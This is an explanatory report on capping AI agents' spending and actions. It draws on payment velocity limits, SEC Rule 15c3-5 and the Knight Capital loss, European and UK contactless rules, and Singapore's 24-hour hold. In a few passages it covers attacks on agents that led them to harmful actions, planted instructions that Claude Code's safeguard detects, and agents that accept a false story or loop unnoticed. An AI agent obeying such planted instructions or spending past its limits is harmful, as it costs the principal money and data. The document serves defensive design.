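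The limit should count files and recipients rather than commands and messages, because one command can delete a folder of 10,000 files and one email can go to 400 clients.

The cap on total value is harder to apply to an AI agent, because actions such as sending an email and deleting a file have no obvious common unit. One solution is to group actions by how much harm they can do and whether anyone can undo them, then give each group its own cap.

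*Revisable by Design* (2026) provides a simple way to sort actions by whether someone can undo them:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file.
- Others have an exact reverse, such as renaming a file.
- Others allow only compensation at a cost, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- The rest allow no compensation, such as sending a competitor the firm's confidential prices.

Better tools can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible, which a more capable agent can't do. For example, if the delete command moves files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, users have that long to recover a file the agent deleted by mistake.

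*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the original state, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it.

In another test, a colleague edited a file after an agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original but erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs but needed a person when they overlapped. A backup is therefore most useful if the principal notices the agent's mistake before anyone else edits the file.

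Of the 536 agent tools that Waghmare and Sufi classified, 333 changed nothing. They put more than half of the other 203 in the strictest of their five classes. These were draft judgments made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the old one in only 75 cases and was stricter in 67. A firm's staff will probably disagree about classifications too, so it makes sense to put doubtful or unfamiliar actions in the strictest class until someone reviews them.

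An action's severity alone isn't enough to decide whether it needs approval. In recordings of 29 successful attacks on agents, requiring approval only for severe actions would have covered 9 of the harmful actions. A rule also based on whether the agent had already read data, and where the agent might send that data, would have covered all 29. That full coverage depends partly on treating ordinary web visits as possible leaks, and the 29 attacks exclude 18 others that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't tie to a particular action. Still, the result suggests that it's sensible to tighten the cap on outside messages once an agent has opened confidential files.

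Mohammadi proposes one budget for everything, measured by the loss that would remain after refunds and repairs. If an order costs v and the firm can recover a fraction r of it, the remaining loss is

v × (1 − r)

If 75% of a $10,000 order is recoverable on average, the average loss is $2,500. Because recovery varies, the simulation charged $5,200 against the budget for such an order, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. Signing a long contract would use up more of the budget than placing an order the firm could cancel.

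In the simulation, this approach allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the full price of every order. But it depends heavily on accurate labels. When attackers falsely labelled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi acknowledges that leaked data and a damaged reputation are hard to value in dollars. For most small firms, separate caps will be easier to set and explain.

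### Caps for an office agent

Consider an agent that pays a small firm's invoices, writes to its suppliers and deletes old files. Its caps might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Harm from one action | Actions | Can the firm undo it? | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Reading invoices, drafting emails | Nothing to undo | No cap |
| Small | Moving files to the bin | Yes, for 30 days | 200 files |
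| Small | Emailing existing suppliers | No, but it can send a correction | 40 recipients |
| Moderate | Paying existing suppliers' invoices that match an order | Only if the supplier refunds it | 15 payments and $6,000 |
| Large | Paying a new supplier, accepting a contract, emptying the bin | Rarely | Zero without approval |

Suppose the manager asks the agent to clear out an old project, and it picks the wrong folder. Deleting one file a second, it reaches the 200-file cap after three minutes and 20 seconds. The manager can restore all the files from the bin, because the agent wasn't allowed to empty it. The agent can keep paying invoices, since deletions have their own cap.

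A single cap of 255 actions a day would allow the same total but work much worse. The agent could send 255 emails, or use all its actions on files and then be unable to pay the electricity bill.

A limit on the number of emails works poorly because a thank-you note and an email accepting a $20,000 quote each count as one, though the second may create a contract. The firm could have the agent place orders through a separate tool that requires approval, and tell suppliers that only a numbered order commits the firm. It could also hold any email that mentions a price. Even with these measures, a supplier might still argue that the firm had agreed.

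If the firm later lets the agent book travel, some bookings will change groups when their cancellation deadlines pass. A hotel room with free cancellation until Friday, for example, is expensive to cancel on Saturday. Free bookings need a cap too, because an agent that reserves 30 restaurant tables and cancels 29 may cause restaurants to turn other customers away, even though the cancellations cost its principal nothing.

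The firm should write these rules in a form that software can enforce and an auditor can read. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format in which each rule specifies who may take an action, what it affects and under what conditions. The rule then allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. Each exception has a named approver and expires after a set period. A rule for the office agent might allow up to 200 file deletions a day and refer any more to the manager, although separate software would have to count them.

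### The case for stock-market rules instead

Payment rules would need so many changes to suit AI agents that they may seem the wrong place to start. Stock markets already have rules for software that acts faster than anyone can watch. Those rules treat a malfunctioning program as an ordinary danger, and they don't depend on activity happening at a human pace.

The main US example is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* gives the example of trading software that can place 1,000 orders a second. If the software malfunctioned and repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each, it could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

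The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a customer's total credit limit or the firm's capital limit. Brokers must also have controls to block orders with an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must control the financial limits itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

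The SEC wanted the checks to be automatic and to happen before an order reaches the market. Brokers should count orders when they enter them, whether or not they result in trades, though they can discount orders that are unlikely to go through. The check for duplicate orders can be more tolerant for a high-frequency trader than for an ordinary investor, and a speed check for agents should vary in the same way. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), manual checks are enough only for orders that people handle entirely by hand.

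#### Knight Capital

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician updated seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so new orders reactivated it on that server.

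The old code used to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and didn't retest the code, so the eighth server kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

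Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Staff were supposed to watch a monitoring screen, but it didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

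Knight's loss was about 7% of the total value of its unwanted positions. If an automatic stop had limited those positions to $2 million, the loss at the same rate would have been about $140,000. It might have been higher, since some orders could have been on their way when the limit took effect. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the first enforcement action under the rule.

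Mohammadi's simulation also supports this. It included a control that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached a limit. When the loss figures arrived late by as long as the buying rush had lasted, losses ended up at 2.2 times the limit.

#### What to take from each

Payment systems already check each card payment automatically before approving it. Trading rules add a total that covers several places at once and an explicit search for duplicates and other software errors. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can allow $200,000 on each, but it can't move unused allowance from one to another unless it tracks the total. A firm whose agent uses cards from five issuers could similarly split a $1,000 daily budget into $200 per card, but this would block a $300 purchase even when the other four cards are idle.

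Trading rules also make someone accountable for the limits. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a limit and how it checks that the limit is still suitable. An auditor could reasonably expect the same of a firm that uses an office agent, but it would be a lot to expect of a parent who uses a shopping assistant.

A card payment also names the payee and the type of business, so an agent's principal can set a rule that allows stationery purchases and refuses payments to a stranger's bank account. Cards also come with a dispute process, though it may be uncertain for agents. A broker can check a share order against the market price, but a web designer's invoice has no public price, so the firm has to compare it with what it agreed to pay.

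So the objection is right about how to enforce a limit, but stock-market rules are a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to buy. The office agent needs an approved list of suppliers, borrowed from payment rules, and an automatic stop across all its accounts, borrowed from stock-market rules. Its emails and deletions still need separate caps, because both sets of rules count only money or shares.

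## Setting the thresholds and estimating false positives

The numbers in the office agent's caps were only illustrations. To choose real ones, a firm needs to know how much the agent has to spend to do its job, which sets the lowest useful cap. It also needs to know how much it could lose before someone stops a faulty agent, which sets the highest cap it should accept.

### Starting from the loss

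The earlier formula for the most a thief can take under a 24-hour cap also works for agents and for windows of any length. If an agent can spend B dollars in each rolling window of W hours, and up to D hours can pass between its first bad payment and the moment somebody stops it, the most the principal can lose is

B × (D/W, rounded up)

To see why, split the D hours into blocks of W hours. The agent can spend up to B in each block, including the last one, even if it is shorter than W hours.

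A fixed window adds one more allowance, because of the midnight problem:

B × (D/W, rounded up) + B

Suppose an agent has a cap of $200 a day and its principal checks the account every twelve hours. Twelve hours is half a window, which rounds up to one, so with a rolling window the agent can spend at most $200 between checks. If the cap resets at midnight, it can spend up to $400.

D is easy to underestimate because it includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and switch the agent off. Someone who checks at 9:00 one morning and 9:20 the next leaves the agent unchecked for 24 hours and 20 minutes, so D/W rounds up to two and the worst case under the rolling cap doubles to $400.

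A firm can also base the cap on the largest loss it can absorb. Suppose that is $3,000, and nobody watches the agent from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. Those 63 hours round up to three days, so the firm can set a rolling cap of $1,000 a day. If the cap resets at midnight, it has to be $750, because the gap touches four calendar days. Adding a check often costs less than keeping a cap so low that it blocks legitimate spending. If someone looks at the account at noon on Saturday, the longest gap falls to 45 hours, and the rolling cap can rise to $1,500 a day for the same maximum loss.

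*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells the story of an engineering team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill for using the AI models came to $47,000. A rolling cap of $200 a day would have limited the bill to about $2,200.

The formula assumes that the system knows each amount in advance and reserves it before the money goes out, as Wang's software does. But the cost of a request to an AI model is known only when the model has finished answering. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and in one of Ye and Tan's tests an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. For costs like these, B should include the price of the most expensive single request, or of several if the agent can make several at once.

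### Why most flags are wrong

A cap based only on how much the firm is willing to lose may be so high that the agent never reaches it. To catch problems earlier, the firm could add a lower cap or a rule triggered by suspicious patterns. Either will also stop some legitimate payments, and when fraud is rare, the legitimate payments stopped can easily outnumber the fraudulent ones.

Imagine a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A rule catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

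| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,590 payments the rule flags, only 600, or about 6%, are fraudulent. The rule wrongly flags just one legitimate payment in a hundred, but there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

"False-positive rate" usually means the share of legitimate payments that the rule flags (1% here), but people sometimes use it for the share of flags that are wrong (94% here). Buyers comparing fraud tools need to know which one each seller is quoting.

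Catching more fraud would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the rule caught all 1,000 frauds, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If it instead flagged 0.1% of legitimate payments and still caught 600 frauds, 38% of its flags would be correct.

False positives also add up across rules. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of honest sessions, would together send 47% of sessions to review, so they set one allowance for the whole group. The detectors caught 26% of bad sessions at an allowance of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Raising the allowance from 5% to 10% would therefore have flagged more honest sessions without catching more bad ones.

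Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often agents make bad payments. The rate could be higher than for ordinary cards, because it includes the agent's own mistakes as well as fraud. If one payment in 100 were bad, 38% of the payments flagged by the rule in the table would be bad.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the loss is large enough. Let p be the probability that a payment is bad, L the loss if a bad payment goes through, and C the cost of wrongly stopping a good one. Letting the payment through costs p × L on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × C. Stopping is cheaper when

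(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to

p > C / (L + C)

Suppose every payment in the table is a $300 order, which the firm would lose entirely if it were fraudulent. Wrongly stopping an order costs $20 in staff time and late delivery. The firm should therefore stop an order when the probability of fraud is above 20/320, or 6.25%. A flagged order has a 5.7% chance of being fraudulent, so the firm should let it through unless other information about the order raises that chance enough. Stopping every flagged order would prevent $180,000 in fraud losses but cost $199,800 in wrongly stopped orders.

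The threshold is much higher for a $50 bill that keeps the firm's website online. If missing the payment would cost $2,000 in sales, the threshold is 2,000/2,050, so the firm should stop the payment only if it's about 98% sure that something is wrong.

The cost rule depends on a decent estimate of p, and a new agent's principal rarely has one. The cap on total spending doesn't require that estimate, so it should stay in place even if the cost rule would allow every individual payment.

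A version of the cost rule is already in commercial use. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that decides whether to accept an order or send it to an investigator. Holding up a good order costs Amazon its profit on the sale plus "friction", such as a coupon for the annoyed customer. If investigations were free, the rule would be exactly C/(L + C).

With a profit margin of 10% and friction of $20, C is $70 and L is $450 for a $500 pair of shoes, so Amazon should investigate when the probability of fraud is above 13%. For a $20 order, C is $22 and L is $18, and the threshold rises to 55%. If each investigation costs $5, the thresholds rise to 14% and 68%. The threshold falls as the price rises, but never below 10%, because the profit at stake rises too. Butler and colleagues reject the simpler method of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud,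 which would send almost every expensive order to an investigator.

They also warn that fraudsters probe for the threshold and then place orders just below it, so when the system learns from past orders, it gives more weight to those near the threshold. A principal who uses a fixed threshold should expect a dishonest seller to probe for it and stay just below it, but should not expect this of an agent that is merely faulty.

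Srivastava and Paul's detectors cost $138 to run over test payments worth $18, mostly because of human reviews at $1 each. They estimate that the detectors would cost less than the payments they protect if the typical payment were above about five cents. At $5 a payment, the cost, including missed fraud, would be 22% of the money protected. For very small payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest that people review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each payment.

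The hardest part of the rule is choosing L and C. For its experiment, *SecureBank* (2025) assumes that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a wrong flag, which implies a threshold of about 2%. With the cutoff that minimised total cost under that assumption, its system caught 85 of 98 frauds and wrongly flagged 34 payments. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) argues that wrongly declining a customer can cost more over time than a single fraud. If so, the threshold should be above 50%. A firm that is unsure which ratio to use could try several and see whether its decision changes.

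### What banks' own data show

The totals that velocity limits cap have long been used to detect fraud. In *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, Whitrow, Hand and colleagues (2009) used real card data to compare judging each payment separately with combining an account's payments over a period. In their two case studies, combining payments helped in many situations but not all, and the length of the period made a large difference. Combining worked particularly well with random forests, which classify by a vote across many decision trees. A principal who also wants a cap to help detect fraud should therefore try several windows instead of assuming that 24 hours is best.

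Banks often have to wait to find out whether a flag was right. According to Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), investigators can check only a small number of alerts, and the status of most other payments is known only several days later, after customers have had time to report fraud. An estimate of false positives based on last week's payments may therefore change. Outsiders know even less, because researchers often censor their results. Bolton and Hand, who reported this in a 2002 review, wrote that researchers also avoid describing their methods in detail because criminals could use the information.

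This makes the figures in Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, unusually useful. Working with the Spanish bank BBVA, they had records of about 900 million card transactions over roughly three years. They built a model that drew on each card's history, including the average time between payments and the number of different merchants. They then tested it against the bank's existing system on 1.85 million transactions:

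| System | Good payments flagged | Cost of wrong flags | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, ignoring amounts | 53,592 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first version of the new model cut false positives by 81% but would have cost the bank more overall. It missed only about 500 more frauds than the existing system, but the ones it missed were much larger. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each payment's risk score by its amount before applying the threshold. This version had more false positives than the first, but still 54% fewer than the existing system, and it reduced the total cost by about €190,000.

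The bank's cost per wrong flag also looks very low, at about €1.10 in the existing system. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the blocked payments would succeed on a second try and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on the rest. They did not count the inconvenience to the cardholder. If a principal copies an issuer's threshold, that threshold will reflect the issuer's estimate of what a false positive costs, which may be far too low for an agent that pays urgent bills.

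The test was also limited because all its transactions came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point. About one payment in 43 on those cards was fraudulent, compared with roughly one in 7,400 across all the bank's records. Before the new model took amounts into account, 41% of its flags were correct. That share would probably have been much lower on ordinary cards.

The same caution applies to newer results. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, 86% of the payments flagged by the final model were fraudulent. The model caught 1,141 frauds, missed 2,923 and wrongly flagged 190 legitimate payments. But more than 3% of the payments in that test were fraudulent. If the model caught the same share of frauds and wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate payments in a million payments with 1,000 frauds, it would catch 281 frauds and wrongly flag about 1,660 payments.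 Only about 14% of the flagged payments would then be fraudulent.

Estimates of the total cost of false declines need similar care. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research that wrongly blocked sales came to $118 billion, against $9 billion of actual card fraud. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a shopper whose card fails may pay with another one, and the issuer loses only its fee. At 1.75%, the fees on $118 billion would be about $2.1 billion, which is less than the fraud. Merchants have more to lose, since Javelin also reported that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline, and another 26% bought less.

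### Which blocked requests did the principal want?

Research on agent budgets has focused more on the money saved than on the work left undone. In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a test system in which software pays $10 for each data request through a simulated version of UPI, India's instant payment system. A policy that capped spending at $10 a request and $100 a day reduced total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, and 52.8% of requests succeeded.

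Uddin and colleagues describe the 52.8% as the success rate for legitimate requests, but it is the plain average of the success rates in six scenarios. Two of those scenarios were attacks, in which the software presented a forged proof of payment or tried to use the same proof twice. Their success rate was correctly zero, and the system blocked them even with the spending policy switched off.

The budget itself made a difference in only two scenarios:

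| Scenario | Requests in each run | Blocked by the budget | Spending avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 20 | 10 | $100 |
| Overspending | 15 | 5 | $50 |

Two-thirds of the savings ($100 of $150) therefore came from blocking requests in the scenario that was supposed to represent normal use. If the principal wanted all 20 requests in that scenario, the budget had a false-positive rate of 50%, and the principal would gladly have spent that $100. If the principal couldn't afford more than $100 a day, stopping the agent was correct. Uddin and colleagues didn't label individual requests as wanted or unwanted, so readers can't judge the policy by its savings.

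Even a correct budget might have stopped the wrong ten requests, because APEX approves requests in the order they arrive until the money runs out. The paper mathematically defines a better goal, choosing the most useful requests that fit within the budget, but the software doesn't implement it. An agent with $100 left and $200 of work to do should at least assess which tasks matter more before spending the money.

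One way to measure the harm a limit does is to check whether the agent still finishes its work. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems, once with tight limits and once with much looser ones. The tight limits cut token use by 90%. The agents solved 37 problems with the tight limits and 42 with the looser ones. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the tight limits did some harm. The agents used an average of about 3,500 tokens out of a budget of 50,000, so the token budget probably stopped very few of them. A limit of three attempts instead of six, along with reminders of how much budget remained, probably had more effect.

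### A first limit for a new agent

A new agent has no history on which to base a limit, but its task usually has a budget. Suppose a firm has a $2,000 budget for a trade fair and uses three agents to arrange the travel, the stand and the printing. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. The firm could reserve $200 and divide the other $1,800 among the agents according to each job's expected cost. If the agent arranging travel finishes under budget, the firm can add the remainder to the reserve.

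Each agent's daily cap has to be at least as large as the largest payment that agent needs to make. If the stand costs $900, the agent responsible for buying it can't do so under a cap of $300 a day, even though the total budget is large enough.

For continuing work, such as ordering office supplies, the firm can start with trial runs in which the agent prepares orders but doesn't place them. Suppose the orders come to between $40 and $160 a day over 20 working days. A cap of $160 could stop legitimate orders about once a month, because if the days are all alike, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the next day's orders will be the largest yet. A cap of $200 leaves some room, provided the firm can bear the loss it allows. The trial should also include a busy period, because orders on 20 quiet days in August may be smaller than those in December.

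Another option is shadow mode, in which the system records what a limit would have blocked without blocking it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes how PayPal does this in the system that more than 12,000 of its developers use to access AI models. New budgets begin in shadow mode so that a badly written rule doesn't cut off the whole company. Administrators can also test a draft rule on current usage before switching it on, much as a firm could test a limit by replaying an agent's old logs.

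Shadow mode alone would be risky for an agent with a payment card, because no cap would limit its spending if it malfunctioned. The firm could instead enforce a cap of $400 a day while running a cap of $200 in shadow mode. After a month, it could review the orders that the lower cap would have blocked and count the ones it wanted. That count gives the firm its own estimate of false positives, which is more useful than a figure from a bank.

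#### Raising the limit

PayPal puts developers in three tiers with increasing allowances. Developers can request a move to a higher tier if their usage qualifies, and the promotion expires automatically. Automatic expiry of increases would also suit agents well, since a limit raised for a busy week could otherwise stay high for years.

If an agent has made n payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Srivastava and Paul apply this rule to their own detectors. In one test, none of 80 legitimate samples triggered a false alarm, so they report a false alarm rate of up to 3.8% rather than zero. An agent that has made 100 correct payments might still get three in every hundred wrong. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 300 payments without an error, or 15 weeks at 20 payments a week.

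A good record with small payments is also weak evidence about large ones. Srivastava and Paul mention warm-up fraud, an old card scheme in which a fraudster builds a record of honest transactions before stealing. A seller could do the same to an agent. The cap should therefore rise in small steps and never go above the amount the firm can afford to lose, however good the record.

For the office-supplies agent, the steps might be:

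| Record so far | Daily cap without approval |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| 100 payments without an error | $100 |
| 300 payments without an error | $200 |

Until the cap reaches $200, any order that would exceed it needs the manager's approval. After a serious error or a major update to the agent, the cap goes back to $50 and the count starts again.

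## Choosing what happens when the limit is reached

In most of the examples so far, a payment that would break the limit fails. A firm can instead let the payment through with a warning, require step-up authentication (an extra proof of identity or consent), or place a hold, which delays the payment so that the principal can still cancel it. The choice matters a lot for false positives, because delaying a legitimate order for printer paper by a day does much less harm than blocking it.

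| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A few seconds of reading | None, unless somebody acts on the warning |
| Decline | The purchase fails, and she has to find another way to pay | Stops this payment, but the thief can try a smaller one or wait for the limit to reset |
| Authenticate | A few seconds if she has her PIN or phone to hand, otherwise the same as a decline | Stops a thief who lacks the proof, but not one who can trick her into giving it |
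| Hold | A delay, and perhaps a late fee | The thief has to wait, and gets nothing if she notices in time |

A warning works only if it changes somebody's mind. The Straits Times' *Who, what and why* describes how DBS, Singapore's largest bank, plans to question customers who make risky transfers, including about who requested the money and whether they have met the recipient in real life. The bank calls these questions "cognitive breaks" because they interrupt someone who is acting under a scammer's pressure. It may step in, depending on the answers. DBS says more than 99.9% of its transactions are legitimate, so it wants to question only customers whose transfers look risky.

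Software can also warn an agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds any. The post does not separately report how often the warning works. An agent that has already accepted a false story may answer a bank's questions just as a deceived customer would, so a warning about spending should also go to the principal.

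### The European contactless rule

A shopper who taps a card on a terminal usually doesn't enter a PIN, so anyone who finds the card can use it. European law limits how far that can go. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when payment firms may skip strong customer authentication, which normally means two separate proofs, such as the card and its PIN. They may skip it for a contactless payment of up to €50 if one of these conditions also holds:

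- The previous contactless payments since the last authentication come to no more than €150.
- The cardholder has made no more than five contactless payments in a row since the last authentication.

*Contactless payments at point of sale*, the European Banking Authority's answer to a bank's question, states that the issuer applies either the value limit or the count limit, and that it may be better to choose one at the outset. The issuer can still demand authentication before the limit is reached if it suspects fraud.

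The choice changes how much a thief can spend:

| Issuer's choice | Most that anyone can spend without authenticating | Most payments |
|---|---|---|
| Five payments | 5 × €50 = €250 | 5 |
| €150, including the new payment | €150 | No limit |
| €150, counting only previous payments | €150 + €50 = €200 | No limit |

The wording allows two readings of the €150 limit. The regulation applies the limit to the total of "previous" payments, so a card with exactly €150 on its counter could still be used for one more payment of €50. The European Banking Authority's answer refers to the sum of all the payments, which suggests the new one counts too. An issuer that accepted any payment meeting either condition couldn't let through more than €250.

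The count limit allows the larger theft, but it also interrupts honest customers more often if they make small payments. Someone who buys a €3 coffee every morning has to enter her PIN for the sixth coffee, after spending only €15, whereas under the value limit she could buy 50 coffees without entering it.

Both counters reset only after authentication, not daily, so the most a thief can take stays the same no matter how long the theft goes unnoticed. The offline limits on chip cards have the same effect.

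### Giving up fixed numbers in the UK

The UK had higher limits. According to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, a contactless card payment could be up to £100. Cardholders had to enter a PIN after making a certain number of payments or spending a certain amount, which was capped at £300.

On 19 March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, removed the numerical limits from its rule on contactless payments. The FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026) now lets a firm skip authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies as posing a "low level of risk".

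The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises the guidance that came with the change. Firms may judge risk by the customer's usual spending, behaviour and location. They may also keep using the size of the payment, the running total and the number of payments since the last PIN, so a bank can keep its old limits and still comply. Firms should monitor their overall fraud rate, because a significant rise could mean they are letting through payments that aren't low-risk. They should also think about vulnerable customers and consider letting people set their own limits.

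There is a good case for the change, because a fixed limit treats a £110 weekly shop at someone's usual supermarket as riskier than a £90 purchase in a city they have never visited. Banks also have a reason to use their new freedom carefully, since UK customers are protected when a thief uses their card.

On the other hand, with a fixed limit, everybody knows in advance how much a thief can take. If the bank relies on its model's judgment of risk instead and the model is wrong, nothing limits the loss unless the bank has kept a ceiling of its own. A rising fraud rate is also a late warning, since it appears only after thieves have taken the money. And with an average contactless payment of just under £18, the £100 limit can't have bothered many shoppers.

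Not much has changed yet. The FCA understands that most firms are likely to keep their existing limits for now. UK Finance points out that card payments above £100 would also require changes to shop terminals and industry rules.

For an agent with no spending history, the older fixed limits are the better model. Its principal can set a fixed ceiling and use signs of risk only to step in before the agent reaches it. UK phone payments have no £100 limit because the phone verifies its owner every time, by face or thumbprint. An agent paying overnight can't provide that check unless someone is awake to complete it.

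### Singapore's 24-hour hold

Authentication does little to stop scammers who trick an account's owner into transferring money, because the owner can pass any identity check. In 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025, victims made or authorized the transfers themselves, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Singapore therefore requires banks to slow down transfers that would quickly empty an account.

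The requirement is part of the Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines under which banks and phone companies bear certain phishing losses if they neglect their duties. Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims* defines rapid draining as more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaving the account within a day. DBS introduced the check in June 2025, and from 15 October the seven major retail banks increased their surveillance of all digital transactions.

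According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the bank adds each new transaction to the account's withdrawals over a rolling 24-hour window. If the total is more than 50% of the account's balance, the bank either holds the new transaction for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with every later transaction out of the account.

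In its explanation, the association doesn't specify which balance the bank uses. The example below assumes the bank uses the balance at the start of the 24 hours. The account held S$80,000 on Monday morning, so the limit is S$40,000.

| Time | Transaction | Total with this transaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | S$25,000 to a builder | S$25,000 | Goes through |
| Monday 14:00 | S$15,000 to a car dealer | S$40,000 | Goes through, at exactly half |
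| Monday 16:00 | S$2,000 to a furniture shop | S$42,000 | Bank holds it until Tuesday 16:00 |
| Monday 17:00 | S$30 to a friend | S$42,030 | Bank holds it until Tuesday 17:00 |
| Monday 18:00 | Monthly rent by standing instruction | Exempt | Goes through |

The bank tells the customer immediately, in its app or on its website, and explains how to cancel. If she does nothing, the bank sends the money when the 24 hours end. If the bank rejects a payment instead, she can verify it with the bank and then send it again.

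#### Exemptions and urgent payments

The exemptions include recurring payments made by standing instruction or through GIRO (Singapore's direct debit system), and bill payments to organisations that the bank classifies as billers. Cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs aren't affected either.

Customers can't exempt other payees in advance. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explains only that this is for their safety. The likely reason is that a scammer who can persuade someone to send S$50,000 can probably also persuade them to approve the payee first.

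Even a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank can trigger a hold, because the sending bank can't see who owns the other account. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) add that scams have involved moving money between a customer's own accounts before it is stolen. They wrote *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* in reply to newspaper readers who had complained about delays to genuine transfers and asked for an exemption.

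A customer who urgently needs a held payment to go through can verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. The banks advise people to plan ahead for time-sensitive payments, such as share purchases.

#### False positives and gaps

The banks test each account separately, which produces some false positives. Suppose a customer has S$60,000 in one account and S$300,000 in another at the same bank. Moving S$31,000 out of the smaller account triggers the rule, although it is less than 9% of her money there.

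In its February 2026 reply, the Monetary Authority of Singapore acknowledged that the holds had caused some inconvenience and that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate, though it gave no figure. The S$50,000 minimum is meant to limit this disruption, since the association expects that a lower minimum could produce too many false alerts.

There is also no figure for the losses this rule has prevented. The association credits the banks' security measures with averting S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that figure covers all their measures and ends before October.

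A patient thief could also get around this rule. If he took exactly S$40,000 from the example account on Monday, the remaining S$40,000 would be below the minimum. On Tuesday, once 24 hours had passed, he could take the rest without triggering the rule, though the bank's other checks might catch him. The owner would still have had a day to notice the first transfer.

Singapore's banks sometimes delay a change to the account instead of a payment. Since March 2026, DBS customers have had to wait 12 hours to add a payee or raise a transfer limit, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. People add payees much less often than they pay them, so a delay there interrupts fewer legitimate payments.

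### Holding an agent's actions

A hold restores the review time lost when an agent acts quickly. If the office agent prepared a $900 payment at two in the morning, the manager would still have until the next night to review it.

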